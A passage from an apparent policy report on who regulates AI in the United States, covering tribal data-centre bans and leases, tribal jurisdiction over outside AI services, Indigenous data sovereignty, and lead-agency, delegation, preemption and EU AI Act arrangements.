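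Inconsistent settlements could cause more trouble than duplicated demands. Suppose one state's settlement required ChatGPT to end any conversation about suicide immediately, while another's required it to keep talking until the user had contacted a crisis line. OpenAI could follow different rules in different states, but it would have to know where each user was, and one of the rules might lead to deaths. Nothing like this has happened yet. A joint settlement would avoid such a conflict if the states could agree on which rule was safer.

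Adding enforcers would have done little to shorten the delay in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May, and California issued its subpoena four months later. For most of the first two months, enforcers had no public report to act on.

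## AI data centres and services on tribal land

People who live near a planned data centre often learn about it late too. Developers commonly negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, according to Cherokee Nation's *Report on the Impact of Data Centers on the Economy* (2026), and neither Oklahoma nor the federal government keeps a register of planned sites. After a start-up asked the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma to sign such an agreement, the tribe's council responded by imposing a moratorium on data centres on 7 March 2026. The moratorium bars even "inquiries" and "discussions", according to *AI Data Centers and Tribes* (Fitzpatrick, 2026).

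Data centres hold the computers that train and run AI models. They need a lot of land and electricity, and often a lot of water. A tribe can refuse a data centre on its own land but has much less say over one just outside it.

### What tribes have decided

| Tribe | Decision | Terms | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seminole Nation, Oklahoma** | Moratorium, March 2026 | No data centres on tribal land, and no talks about them | The request for secrecy; community health |
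| **Cherokee Nation, Oklahoma** | Ban, August 2026 | No hyperscale data centres on tribally owned or trust land | Water, energy, air and culture |
| **Northern Cheyenne, Montana** | Ban, October 2026 | No current or future projects on tribal land | Water; members' utility bills |
| **Saint Regis Mohawk, New York** | Formal opposition by October 2026 | Opposes hyperscale data centres on or near its territory | Health, water, air, energy and culture |
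| **Colusa Indian Community, California** | Agreed to a lease, March 2026 | Several acres at first, with plans for more than 100 | Economic development and energy independence |
| **Quechan, Arizona and California** | Undecided in June 2026 | Possible lease of nearly 1,000 acres | Income to supplement casinos |

The Cherokee Nation's principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., imposed the nation's ban after a task force studied "hyperscale" data centres, which it described as needing more than 100 megawatts of power. The task force surveyed 1,593 citizens, nearly three quarters of whom had used generative AI. Of the respondents, 64% opposed building such data centres on the reservation, 14% were in favour and 22% were unsure. People chose whether to respond, so the results may not represent all citizens.

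The Cherokee Nation's ban on data centres on tribal land will probably stop very little construction. The task force thought the Nation was unlikely to use its scarce trust land for data centres anyway, and TechRadar's *Cherokee Nation joins list of tribes banning data centers on tribal lands* reports that every hyperscale project in Oklahoma is on non-tribal land. Developers can build on other land inside the reservation without the Nation's support. Anadisgoi, the Nation's news site, says only that the Nation will not consider supporting a project there without "robust consultation".

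The Northern Cheyenne ban is broader. *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026) reports that the council voted unanimously for the ban, which covers server farms, cryptocurrency mines and similar projects "by any similar name or description". That wording should make it harder for a developer to avoid the ban by relabelling a project. *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* (Ironcloud, 2026) reports that the neighbouring Crow Tribe, which opposed the Northern Cheyenne's strict air standards in the 1970s, had taken no position on data centres by late October.

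The Colusa Indian Community, which has 115 members and a 290-acre reservation, owns a power company that has run an independent electricity system for more than two decades. Tribal Business News reports that the company and a Texas developer plan to expand its generating capacity to more than 100 megawatts within 18 months.

### Who controls a project

The Quechan project would be on the Fort Yuma reservation, beside the Colorado River. inewsource (2026) describes a 200-megawatt data centre that would get 60% of its power from solar panels and 40% from natural gas. Another developer wants to build one five times as powerful in Page, Arizona, on land that borders the Navajo Nation. The city agreed in autumn 2025 to sell the 500-acre site for $7 million, according to ICT's *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects* (2026).

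| | Quechan project | Page project |
|---|---|---|
| **Land** | The tribe; the Interior Department usually has to approve a lease of trust land | The city, which agreed to sell it |
| **Water** | The tribe, within its rights to river water; the EPA for discharges | The city for its own supply; Arizona for wells and discharges |
| **Air permits** | The EPA | Arizona, under EPA supervision |
| **Power** | The tribe would sell solar power to the operator | Utilities, under city, state and federal rules |
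| **Historic sites** | The tribe, with federal review if the lease needs federal approval | The city and state; federal review only if a federal agency is involved |

The Quechan council can therefore refuse its project or put conditions in the lease, such as a limit on water use. Council members say mechanical cooling would save water, though the Cherokee task force notes that cooling methods that use less water tend to use more electricity. A neighbour harmed by pollution could sue a private operator, but could sue the tribe only if it had waived its immunity.

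In Page, the LeChee Chapter, a local branch of Navajo government, passed a resolution against the land sale, but the city doesn't have to follow it. The residents worry most about water. The Cherokee task force cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre consumes about 530,000 gallons a day. At that rate the Page project would consume 5.3 million gallons a day, although the amount depends heavily on how it is cooled. Treatment as a state covers pollution but doesn't cover how much water a city sells to a data centre.

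A data centre's location inside a reservation doesn't necessarily give the tribe more control over it. Project Mustang in Claremore, Oklahoma, is on the Cherokee reservation, but the city approved it in May 2026. The city granted each of up to three phases a 25-year property tax exemption, and the developer agreed to contribute more than $250 million over time to local schools, services and programmes. The state issues air permits for data centres' backup generators. A new Oklahoma law makes large electricity users pay for the infrastructure they need, but the task force was unsure how it applies to city-owned utilities like Claremore's.

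The task force also pointed out that a data centre's taxes go to the place that hosts it, while everyone the utility serves can end up paying for new power lines. Cherokee households elsewhere on the reservation could therefore pay more for electricity and get nothing in return.

### When the federal government must consult a tribe

An executive order from 2000 tells federal agencies to consult tribes about policies that affect them, but it gives tribes no right to sue. The National Historic Preservation Act is stronger. Before a federal agency funds or approves a project, it must consider the effects on historic sites and consult any tribe that attaches religious or cultural importance to them. This applies even if the sites are far from the tribe's reservation.

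However, the duty to consult depends on whether a federal agency is involved, not on how much harm the project might do. Suppose a company buys a farm beside a reservation, gets its air permit from the state and buys electricity from a private utility. If the project needs no federal permit, money or land, no federal agency has to consult the tribe, even if there are graves under the farm. For the same reason, no federal agency had to consult the Menominee about the Back Forty mine. If the farm's buyer needed a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Corps would have to consult the tribe, though perhaps only about the part of the project the permit covered.

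After consulting a tribe, an agency can still approve a project over the tribe's objections. But a court can stop the project if the agency skips the consultation. In 2010 a federal judge halted a large solar project on federal land in California because the Interior Department had sent the Quechan many letters without properly consulting them.

President Trump has ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres, exempt some from full environmental review and offer federal land to developers. Projects on federal land would still require consultation under the preservation law, but a shorter environmental review gives a tribe less time and information to prepare its objections. Fitzpatrick found that most of the agencies' initiatives did not mention tribes. *Tribal Concerns Regarding U.S. Data Center Expansion* (2026), a presentation by the intertribal organisation USET, lists insufficient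 consultation among its main concerns.

Tribes can also use state law. In 2025 the Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued over the environmental review of a planned data centre next to its territory in New York. In July 2026 the state paused data centre construction for a year. Ironcloud (2026) described the tribe's lawsuit in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* and called for more lasting change. A pause gives tribes time to negotiate, but it does not create a duty to consult them when construction resumes.

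### AI services from outside companies

An AI company can serve people on a reservation without building anything there. A tribe can make rules for its own members, clinics and schools. The tribe's power over an outside company depends largely on the *Montana* test, which lets it regulate non-members who do business with the tribe or its members, or whose conduct seriously threatens the tribe. Courts have applied this test in cases about a discount store, a bank and a brand of malt liquor, which best show how a court might apply it to AI.

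Suppose a tribal clinic on trust land pays an outside company for software that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The software marks a woman's message about chest pain as routine, and she has a heart attack. A teenage boy in her family, a tribal member, uses a companion chatbot that encourages him to harm himself. The tribe has no contract with the chatbot company.

| | Clinic software | Chatbot app |
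|---|---|---|
| **Who can set rules** | The tribe, by contract and probably by law; federal health agencies | Federal and state governments; the tribe's power is doubtful |
| **Who can check** | The clinic, if the contract gives it access to records and tests | Mostly the company |
| **Who can stop it** | The clinic, by ending its use | A court, if a regulator or injured person sues |
| **Where an injured user can turn** | The federal government for many clinic errors; the courts for the company's errors | State or federal court, or private arbitration if the app's terms require it |

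The *Montana* test covers business relationships like the clinic's contract. The tribe could require the company to test the software on local patients and report mistakes, but it probably couldn't use the contract to regulate the company's other products. In 2014 a federal appeals court let a tribal court hear a claim that a Dollar General manager had molested a teenage tribal member working at a store on trust land. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2016, which left that ruling in place without settling the question nationally.

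Many tribal clinics operate under federal contracts that treat their staff as federal employees when patients claim negligence. A patient harmed by a mistake at one of these clinics would have to bring the claim against the United States. This coverage generally excludes independent contractors, so the patient would need a separate lawsuit against the company that supplied the clinic's software. If the patient sued the company in tribal court, the company might argue that the court had no authority over it. The tribe could make this argument much harder by including a contract term that requires the company to accept tribal law and the authority of tribal courts.

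Her son's case is harder because the company designed and runs the chatbot elsewhere. The tribe could argue that the company does business with a member, since he accepted its terms of service. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that a tribal court could not hear a lawsuit by the estate of Crazy Horse, the Lakota leader, against the makers of a malt liquor that used his name. The companies didn't make or sell the drink on the reservation, and the court did not accept that advertising on the internet amounted to conduct there. The chatbot company has a closer connection because it provides its service directly to someone on the reservation, but a court might still decide that it acts only where its staff and computers are.

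The test's exception for conduct that threatens the tribe probably wouldn't cover a single injury. In a 2008 case about a bank, the Supreme Court said the conduct must "imperil the subsistence" of the tribal community. If a chatbot contributed to several suicides on a small reservation, the tribe would have a stronger argument.

The son could still sue in state or federal court, as other families have sued Character.AI, and the FTC can act against unfair practices by companies with customers on reservations. Tribes can sue too, as the Spirit Lake and Menominee tribes did in 2024, when they took Meta and other social media companies to a California state court over harm to young people. The tribe therefore has more ways to respond to an injury than to prevent one.

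### Rules about AI and data

In September 2025, the University of Oklahoma's Native Nations Center believed that no federally recognised tribe had adopted a law regulating the risks and benefits of AI. The tribal bans on data centres since then are binding, but they do not restrict what an AI system may do. A Cherokee Nation task force has recommended policies on AI, data and cybersecurity, but its recommendations are not law. Meanwhile, the Nation's website offers an automated "virtual guide", where visitors are asked not to share personal details.

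Tribes have a longer history of controlling research and data. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people should govern the collection and use of data about its members, land and culture. This goes beyond ordinary privacy law, which mainly protects individuals. For example, if a published study reported how many of the Colusa community's 115 members had a certain disease, members could face stigma even if names were removed from the health records and nobody could tell who was ill.

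In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, a company that wanted to train a model on recordings of a tribe's language would need the tribe's permission and should offer it some benefit. The principles are not law unless a government adopts them, but a tribe can write them into its contracts.

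A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent may not be enough. In the 1990s members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The university agreed in 2010 to return the samples and pay $700,000.

Some tribes have research review boards that can prevent such misuse. Researchers who want to study people on the Navajo Nation, for example, need approval from its board, which also reviews their papers before publication. Federal research rules recognise tribal laws that give people extra protection. But these boards work best when researchers need a tribe's permission to reach people or records. A company that copies a recording of a ceremony from a public website may never contact the board, and the copyright may belong to whoever made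 the recording rather than to the tribe. Stronger state AI laws might not close this gap, because most state AI laws protect individual consumers and not a tribe's shared interest in its culture.

*Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that tribes can use AI to improve government services, but warns about data privacy. A tribe would lose those improvements if it avoided every outside company, so it has a practical reason to settle who owns the data before it signs a contract.

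### Income against land and water

The Quechan council wants new income partly because online gambling threatens its casino. The council estimated that the data centre and solar farm could pay each adult member $480 a month, and older members nearly $700. "It's about self-sufficiency," councilmember Zion White told inewsource. Willie White, a former council member who opposes the project, said people had too much pride in their land to be "desperate for 400 bucks a month". Opponents also worry about the river, nearby homes and culturally important plants.

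In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) encourages tribes to consider leasing land or selling power to data centres, but advises them to examine water use and local effects. The jobs may be less valuable to tribes than the rent. The Cherokee task force cites a Virginia audit that found data centre construction generated $4.3 billion a year in labour income, compared with $1.2 billion from running the centres. But construction can continue for years, as it has at Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, which the company has expanded repeatedly since 2011. The task force favoured training Cherokee citizens for this work over investing the Nation's money in data centres.

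Supporters and opponents agree that tribal land can make building easier. An executive at Colusa's power company told KUNR (2026) that tribes can often issue permits faster than states, and that a very large gas plant that might be impossible elsewhere in California could be possible on trust land. The executive added that the company's projects meet strict air standards. Krystal Two Bulls, who leads the campaign group Honor the Earth, says reservations are targets for "data colonialism" partly because companies face looser oversight there. A tribe may reasonably reject a state's energy policy, but people downwind would breathe any pollution and, like Albuquerque's residents, cannot vote in tribal elections.

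Faster approval can also remove a federal check. In May 2026 the Interior Department let the Southern Ute Indian Tribe in Colorado sign energy leases without federal approval of each one, according to *Interior approves first tribal energy resource agreement* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026). This gives the tribe more control over its land and makes the tribe's own environmental review more important, because a lease that needs no federal approval may not trigger a federal review.

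Quechan members have a direct way to hold their leaders accountable. More than 150 people attended a meeting about the project, and opponents began a recall effort against the tribe's president, Jonathan Koteen, whom they accuse of secrecy. Koteen denies wrongdoing and says nothing is final. Willie White planned to run for president in December 2026. The Navajo residents of LeChee, however, cannot vote for the Page city council, which agreed to sell the land next to them.

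## Ways of putting one authority in charge

The Navajo residents of LeChee objected to the land sale in Page, Arizona, but no authority had a duty to act on their objection. Lawmakers can create such a duty by giving one authority primary responsibility, so that it must act first and answer for not acting. They can also name a backstop authority to step in if the first one fails. Most current arrangements do only part of this.

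### Seven arrangements

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who can block it | If the lead does nothing | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead agency** | Congress, the president or the agencies | Any agency whose approval a project still needs | The president or Congress can press it or pick another | The Bureau of Indian Affairs missed its target for the Tuba City Dump |
| **Memorandum of understanding** | Usually the agencies | Any agency that signs, by not cooperating | Usually nothing, because courts rarely enforce these agreements | A 2006 agreement on power lines changed little |
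| **Joint rulemaking** | The agencies, sometimes on orders from Congress or the president | Each agency | The old rules stay in force | Later governments undid parts of a joint programme on cars |
| **Federal floor with state enforcement** | Congress | Usually neither level of government can stop the other from suing | States can sue | People in states that don't sue get less protection |
| **Delegation with a federal backstop** | Congress offers it; a state or tribe applies | The federal agency, by rejecting the application | The federal agency can take over, but may have no deadline | Most reservations still have no water quality standards |
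| **Compact** | A tribe or a state | The tribe, the state or the Interior Department | It depends on the terms | A state can refuse to bargain and claim immunity |
| **Full preemption** | Congress | The president, by vetoing the bill | Other governments can't step in | The CFTC claimed sole authority over sports contracts and left its own ban on gaming contracts unenforced |

Under a federal floor, states can act when a federal agency doesn't. Delegation reverses the roles, so a state or tribe runs the programme and a federal agency can take it over.

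An advantage of treating the lead regulator's rules as a minimum is that other regulators can step in without its permission. The 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lets states protect consumers more strictly than federal law does. In February 2025, the bureau dropped a lawsuit that accused Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. New York's attorney general sued over the same accounts that May. By contrast, a tribe without water standards can't easily make the EPA write them, though it can write its own.

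Much of the appeal of full preemption is that it needs no coordination between governments. But if Congress bars state rules without also giving a federal agency the duty and the money to act, nobody is in charge.

### How federal agencies share a field

Congress creates many overlaps. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies, and that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily.

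In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that merging agencies with overlapping authority rarely removes the problem. After Congress put a Director of National Intelligence over the spy agencies, for example, the director still had to coordinate with the Defense Department's own intelligence units. They would rather keep agencies separate, each with its own expertise, and make them work together.

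One way is to require an agency to consult another before it acts, but what "consult" means can vary widely. Under the pesticide law, the EPA "may consult" other agencies before it registers a product. Before it writes a general rule, it must ask the departments of agriculture and health for their views and publish a response to any written reply they send within 30 days. The commission that licenses hydroelectric dams can reject other agencies' recommendations only if following them would conflict with its legal duties. The Interior Department can't issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees, which gives the EPA a veto. A tribe with a right to consultation needs to know which of these requirements its right resembles, and it is usually one of the weaker ones.

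More often, agencies sign a memorandum of understanding that divides up the work. In a 1954 memorandum, the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC agreed that only one of them would bring a case over a company's prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise. Courts generally don't enforce these agreements, even though they look like contracts.

Freeman and Rossi's best example of a failure is the permitting of long power lines across federal land, which can need permits from several agencies. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and the next year nine agencies signed a memorandum that put the department in the lead. Companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed a new memorandum, which put the departments that manage most of the land in charge of projects there. It also set timelines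 and required a single shared record in place of separate reviews.

The new memorandum was better designed, but power lines remained slow to build. In 2011 the Obama administration picked seven for faster review, and two of them, SunZia and TransWest Express, didn't begin construction until 2023. Disputes over private or military land also delayed them, and a lead agency that shortens the federal review still can't force a landowner to sell.

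In joint rulemaking, agencies write one rule together. A joint rule binds them more firmly, because changing it takes an act of Congress or another formal rulemaking. Joint rules are uncommon, and Freeman and Rossi count 139 among 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or 3.9%.

Their main example is a car rule from that year. Carmakers faced fuel economy standards from NHTSA, planned greenhouse gas standards from the EPA, and California's own greenhouse gas standards, which 13 other states had adopted. The two federal agencies used different computer models and had different legal powers. For instance, NHTSA could let a company pay a fine and keep selling cars that missed its standard, but the EPA could not. The agencies' staff met regularly, often daily. They agreed on common data and test procedures, and gave small manufacturers a temporary alternative standard. California agreed to accept cars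 that met the federal rule.

The agreement did not survive changes of government. In 2019 the EPA revoked California's permission to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars, and in 2025 Congress cut NHTSA's fines for missing the fuel economy standards to zero. Joint rulemaking can give companies one set of rules for some years, but it can't bind the next president or Congress.

### Objections to coordination

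Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the policies the article describes, which may have made her optimistic about what presidents can do. But the article acknowledges that agencies sometimes ignore their agreements, and that serious disputes need someone with the power to settle them.

In *The More the Merrier*, a reply to Freeman and Rossi, Biber (2012) objects that their leading examples involve agencies with a common goal. Other agencies compete, lobby each other or hold vetoes over each other, and these relationships create different risks. For example, an interest group that wants to stop a mine has to win over only one agency if that agency can veto the project, but it has to win over two if either can approve the mine alone. Biber also wants more evidence about what happens inside agencies, such as whether engineers and lawyers respond differently to a new task.

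This objection matters a great deal for the cases in Indian country and the states, because a memorandum can't do much when regulators have opposing goals. EPA and NHTSA both wanted cleaner cars, but Utah wanted to stop Kalshi's sports contracts while the CFTC wanted to protect them.

A reader who commented on Jotwell's review of Freeman and Rossi's article said that coordination also has to deal with relations between the federal government and the states. The article relies on the president to push federal agencies to coordinate. But the president can't give orders to a governor or a tribal chair, so disputes among federal, state and tribal governments end up with Congress or the courts.

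Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may make it less clear who is accountable within the executive branch and may insulate agencies from the president. Voters who dislike a joint decision may then find that no one accepts responsibility for it.

Backstop agencies can also add their own layers of review, when in theory they should act as substitutes if another agency fails. Li's *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition* found that this happened in China's regulation of foreign investment because each agency gained from expanding its role. A law that creates a backstop therefore has to specify when the backstop may act, or it could become one more permit requirement.

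### What the evaluations found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has suggested that the FBI lead a national strategy on scams, which 13 agencies now work to prevent. The suggestion is one of many from GAO's reports on overlapping federal programmes, which it has published every year for 16 years. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) credits action on its suggestions with about $774.3 billion in savings and extra revenue, though Government Executive (2026) reports that officials called this figure a "rough estimate". Government Executive also reports that agencies had fully or partly carried out 1,662 of GAO's recommendations, or 77%. GAO made 97 new suggestions in 2026, and 610 remain open.

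These impressive numbers are weak evidence about which arrangement works best, because they combine many kinds of reform and measure money rather than harm prevented. The Navajo uranium plan is more useful evidence on named tasks because GAO compared its results with its targets, although extra money arrived at the same time.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has looked more closely at memoranda. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) notes that hundreds of these agreements exist, with no uniform framework for writing or monitoring them. In June the Conference advised agencies to:

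- make one official responsible for carrying out each agreement;
- choose a lead, co-leads or a coordinating group when three or more agencies sign;
- include a way to settle disputes and measures of progress;
- set an end date or review the agreement regularly;
- publish agreements that affect the public, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

This is sensible advice, but agencies are free to ignore it. Some of it is also old. *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), a report to the Conference, had already proposed that agencies adopt coordination policies and track the results.

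Regulators can remain rivals for a long time without a working agreement. In 2010 Congress divided authority over derivatives between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC and called on them to consult and cooperate. When the two agencies signed a new memorandum in March 2026, the SEC (2026) complained in its announcement of decades of "regulatory turf wars".

### Choosing a lead for each task

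*Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) divides regulation into tasks, including funding, research, setting standards, issuing permits, inspection and enforcement, whereas much of the argument over who should be in charge treats it as a single job. One authority may be best at the first few tasks and another at the rest. For example, a national agency might set the test for an AI system while a state or tribe inspects how its own offices use it.

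Camacho and Glicksman also distinguish three features that people often confuse: how centralised power is, how much it overlaps, and how closely authorities coordinate. Removing an overlap does not make authorities coordinate. For example, the two EPA regional offices involved in the Church Rock cleanup had separate territories, but the work still had to wait for the second office's approval. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) discusses the damage this kind of confusion did when Congress reorganised bank regulation.

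### The European Union's division of work

The European Union has tried to divide responsibility for AI by task and by product. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, sets common rules for 27 countries. National "market surveillance authorities" police AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a country with several authorities must name one as its single point of contact.

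EU countries have chosen different ways to assign responsibilities under the AI Act. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reports that Cyprus gave all the main roles to its communications commissioner, while Finland divided the work among existing agencies. Ireland named some 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). Dividing the work makes some sense because a product safety agency may know more about toys than a new AI regulator would. But a single point of contact coordinates the authorities without taking over their responsibilities. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes Germany's contact point as the link to the European Commission and to other countries' contact points.

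Most EU countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found the majority behind schedule a week before it. Seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Some of the others may have chosen authorities without getting a contact point onto the list, so the list doesn't show how many countries met the deadline.

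The delay is a warning for the United States, because the EU has more power over its members in this respect than Congress has over the states. EU law can require a country to set up an authority, and the Commission can take it to court if it doesn't. Congress can't order a state to run a federal programme, so it would have to offer money or provide a federal regulator for states that declined, as the Clean Water Act does.

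In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU AI Act through a measure known as the AI omnibus. It would postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, most of which were due to take effect in August 2026. It would also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. In April 2026 Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) still described the delay as depending on the proposal's adoption.

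The omnibus would make it clearer who supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a small Irish company builds an app on the same model, an Irish authority would still supervise the app and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the Irish authority needs information about the model to judge a high-risk app, it can ask the AI Office, which must send what it considers relevant within 30 days. Most American states would be in a worse position, because they would have to demand the information from the model's developer. But the Irish authority can't order the developer to retrain the model, and the two supervisors may disagree about whether the model or the app caused a problem.

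People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. For that they need other laws, such as those on defective products.

### A benefits tool used by two governments

Suppose a company in Ohio builds software to screen applications for cash assistance, and Arizona buys it. A tribe in Arizona uses the same software, by agreement with the state, in an assistance programme it runs with federal money.

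On the reservation, several families often share a post office box. The software treats three families who share a box as one household, adds up their incomes and recommends rejecting a mother's application. A caseworker agrees, and the mother loses $400 a month. She can appeal to the tribe and may well win. But the software will make the same mistake with the next family unless someone notices the pattern and gets the company to fix it.

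Under one arrangement, Congress would tell the Department of Health and Human Services to set tests for AI software and to let tribes and states enforce them. Under another, a federal AI regulator would oversee developers, and states could not add rules.

| | Memorandum with Arizona in the lead | Delegation with HHS as backstop | Full preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sets the rule** | The three governments, by agreement | HHS; the tribe can be stricter | The federal AI regulator |
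| **Checks the software** | Arizona | The tribe, for its own programme | The federal AI regulator, if it tests this use |
| **Can get it fixed** | Arizona, through its contract | The tribe, then HHS | The federal AI regulator; Arizona, through its contract |
| **If the lead does nothing** | The tribe can only stop using the software | HHS must step in | No other regulator can step in |
| **Where the mother can turn** | A tribal appeal | A tribal appeal, then a complaint to HHS | A tribal appeal |

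Under the memorandum, Arizona might never see the problem. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 0.1% of the state's 100,000 applicants and 5% of the tribe's 1,000. That makes 100 mistakes in the state programme and 50 in the tribal one, or about 0.15% of all applicants. An official who looks only at the combined figure would probably think the software was working well. Even if the tribe points out the difference, it can't make Arizona act, because the memorandum isn't enforceable.

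Preemption could leave a larger gap. A federal regulator that tests models for dangerous abilities has little reason to check how they handle shared post office boxes. Arizona could still demand that check when it buys software, because preemption usually limits what a state may require as a regulator, not as a customer. A private charity using the same software might have no bargaining power, and the state could no longer protect the charity's applicants by law. The tribe might keep its power to make rules if the federal statute mentioned only states.

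Delegation works best here because the tribe sees the mistakes first and HHS has a duty to help if the tribe can't do the work. It would still fail if HHS never wrote the tests or the tribe had no money. Under a similar arrangement, most reservations still lack water standards. The statute would need to fund tribal staff and set a deadline for HHS to act.

A compact could produce a similar division without a new regulator. The tribe and Arizona could agree that each will report its own error rates and that either can require a correction. But Arizona could refuse to sign, or ask for something in return. Federal officials who want to help could consult ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (February 2026), which has guidance on working with states and tribes but can't oblige any of them to take part.

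### Where the comparison with casinos, rivers and cars weakens

These arrangements come mostly from activities that stay in one place. Albuquerque's sewage reached Isleta at a known point on the Rio Grande, so it was clear whose standard applied. But the benefits software might run on servers in Virginia, under the control of engineers in Ohio, and affect a family in Arizona. Basing authority on where the software runs would put the wrong government in charge, so it is more practical to base it on where the software affects people. Online sportsbooks already check where their customers are. This approach works less well for decisions about training, which affect every customer at once.

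Software can also change after a regulator approves it. A laboratory can test a slot machine's software, and an inspector can later check that the machine still runs the same version. But suppose the Ohio company's tool depends on another developer's model, and that developer replaces it with a newer one. The tribe's error rate might rise from 5% to 8% even though neither the tribe nor Arizona has changed anything. The closest earlier case is Waymo's updates, where regulators learned only later that a fix had failed.

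The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, but not for changes that the company planned and had assessed in advance. This avoids a fresh review of every small update. The rule doesn't help when the software stays the same but circumstances change, for example because Congress alters the income limit for benefits. Regulators would need to collect regular figures on mistakes as well as approve systems before launch.

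The third difference is the number of companies involved. Waymo owns its cars and controls their software, so California could expect results from restricting one permit. The benefits tool involves a model developer, the company in Ohio and two governments that use it. The authority in charge may have a contract with only one of them. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its "provider", usually the company that developed it. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. This makes it harder for a company to sell a system as its own and then blame the supplier.

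Licensing suppliers as well as operators is a partial solution. Many gambling regulators license both slot machine makers and casinos, and they can demand information from a maker because it wants to keep selling in a large market. A tribe with 1,000 benefits applicants has much less influence over the developer of an AI model that millions of people use.
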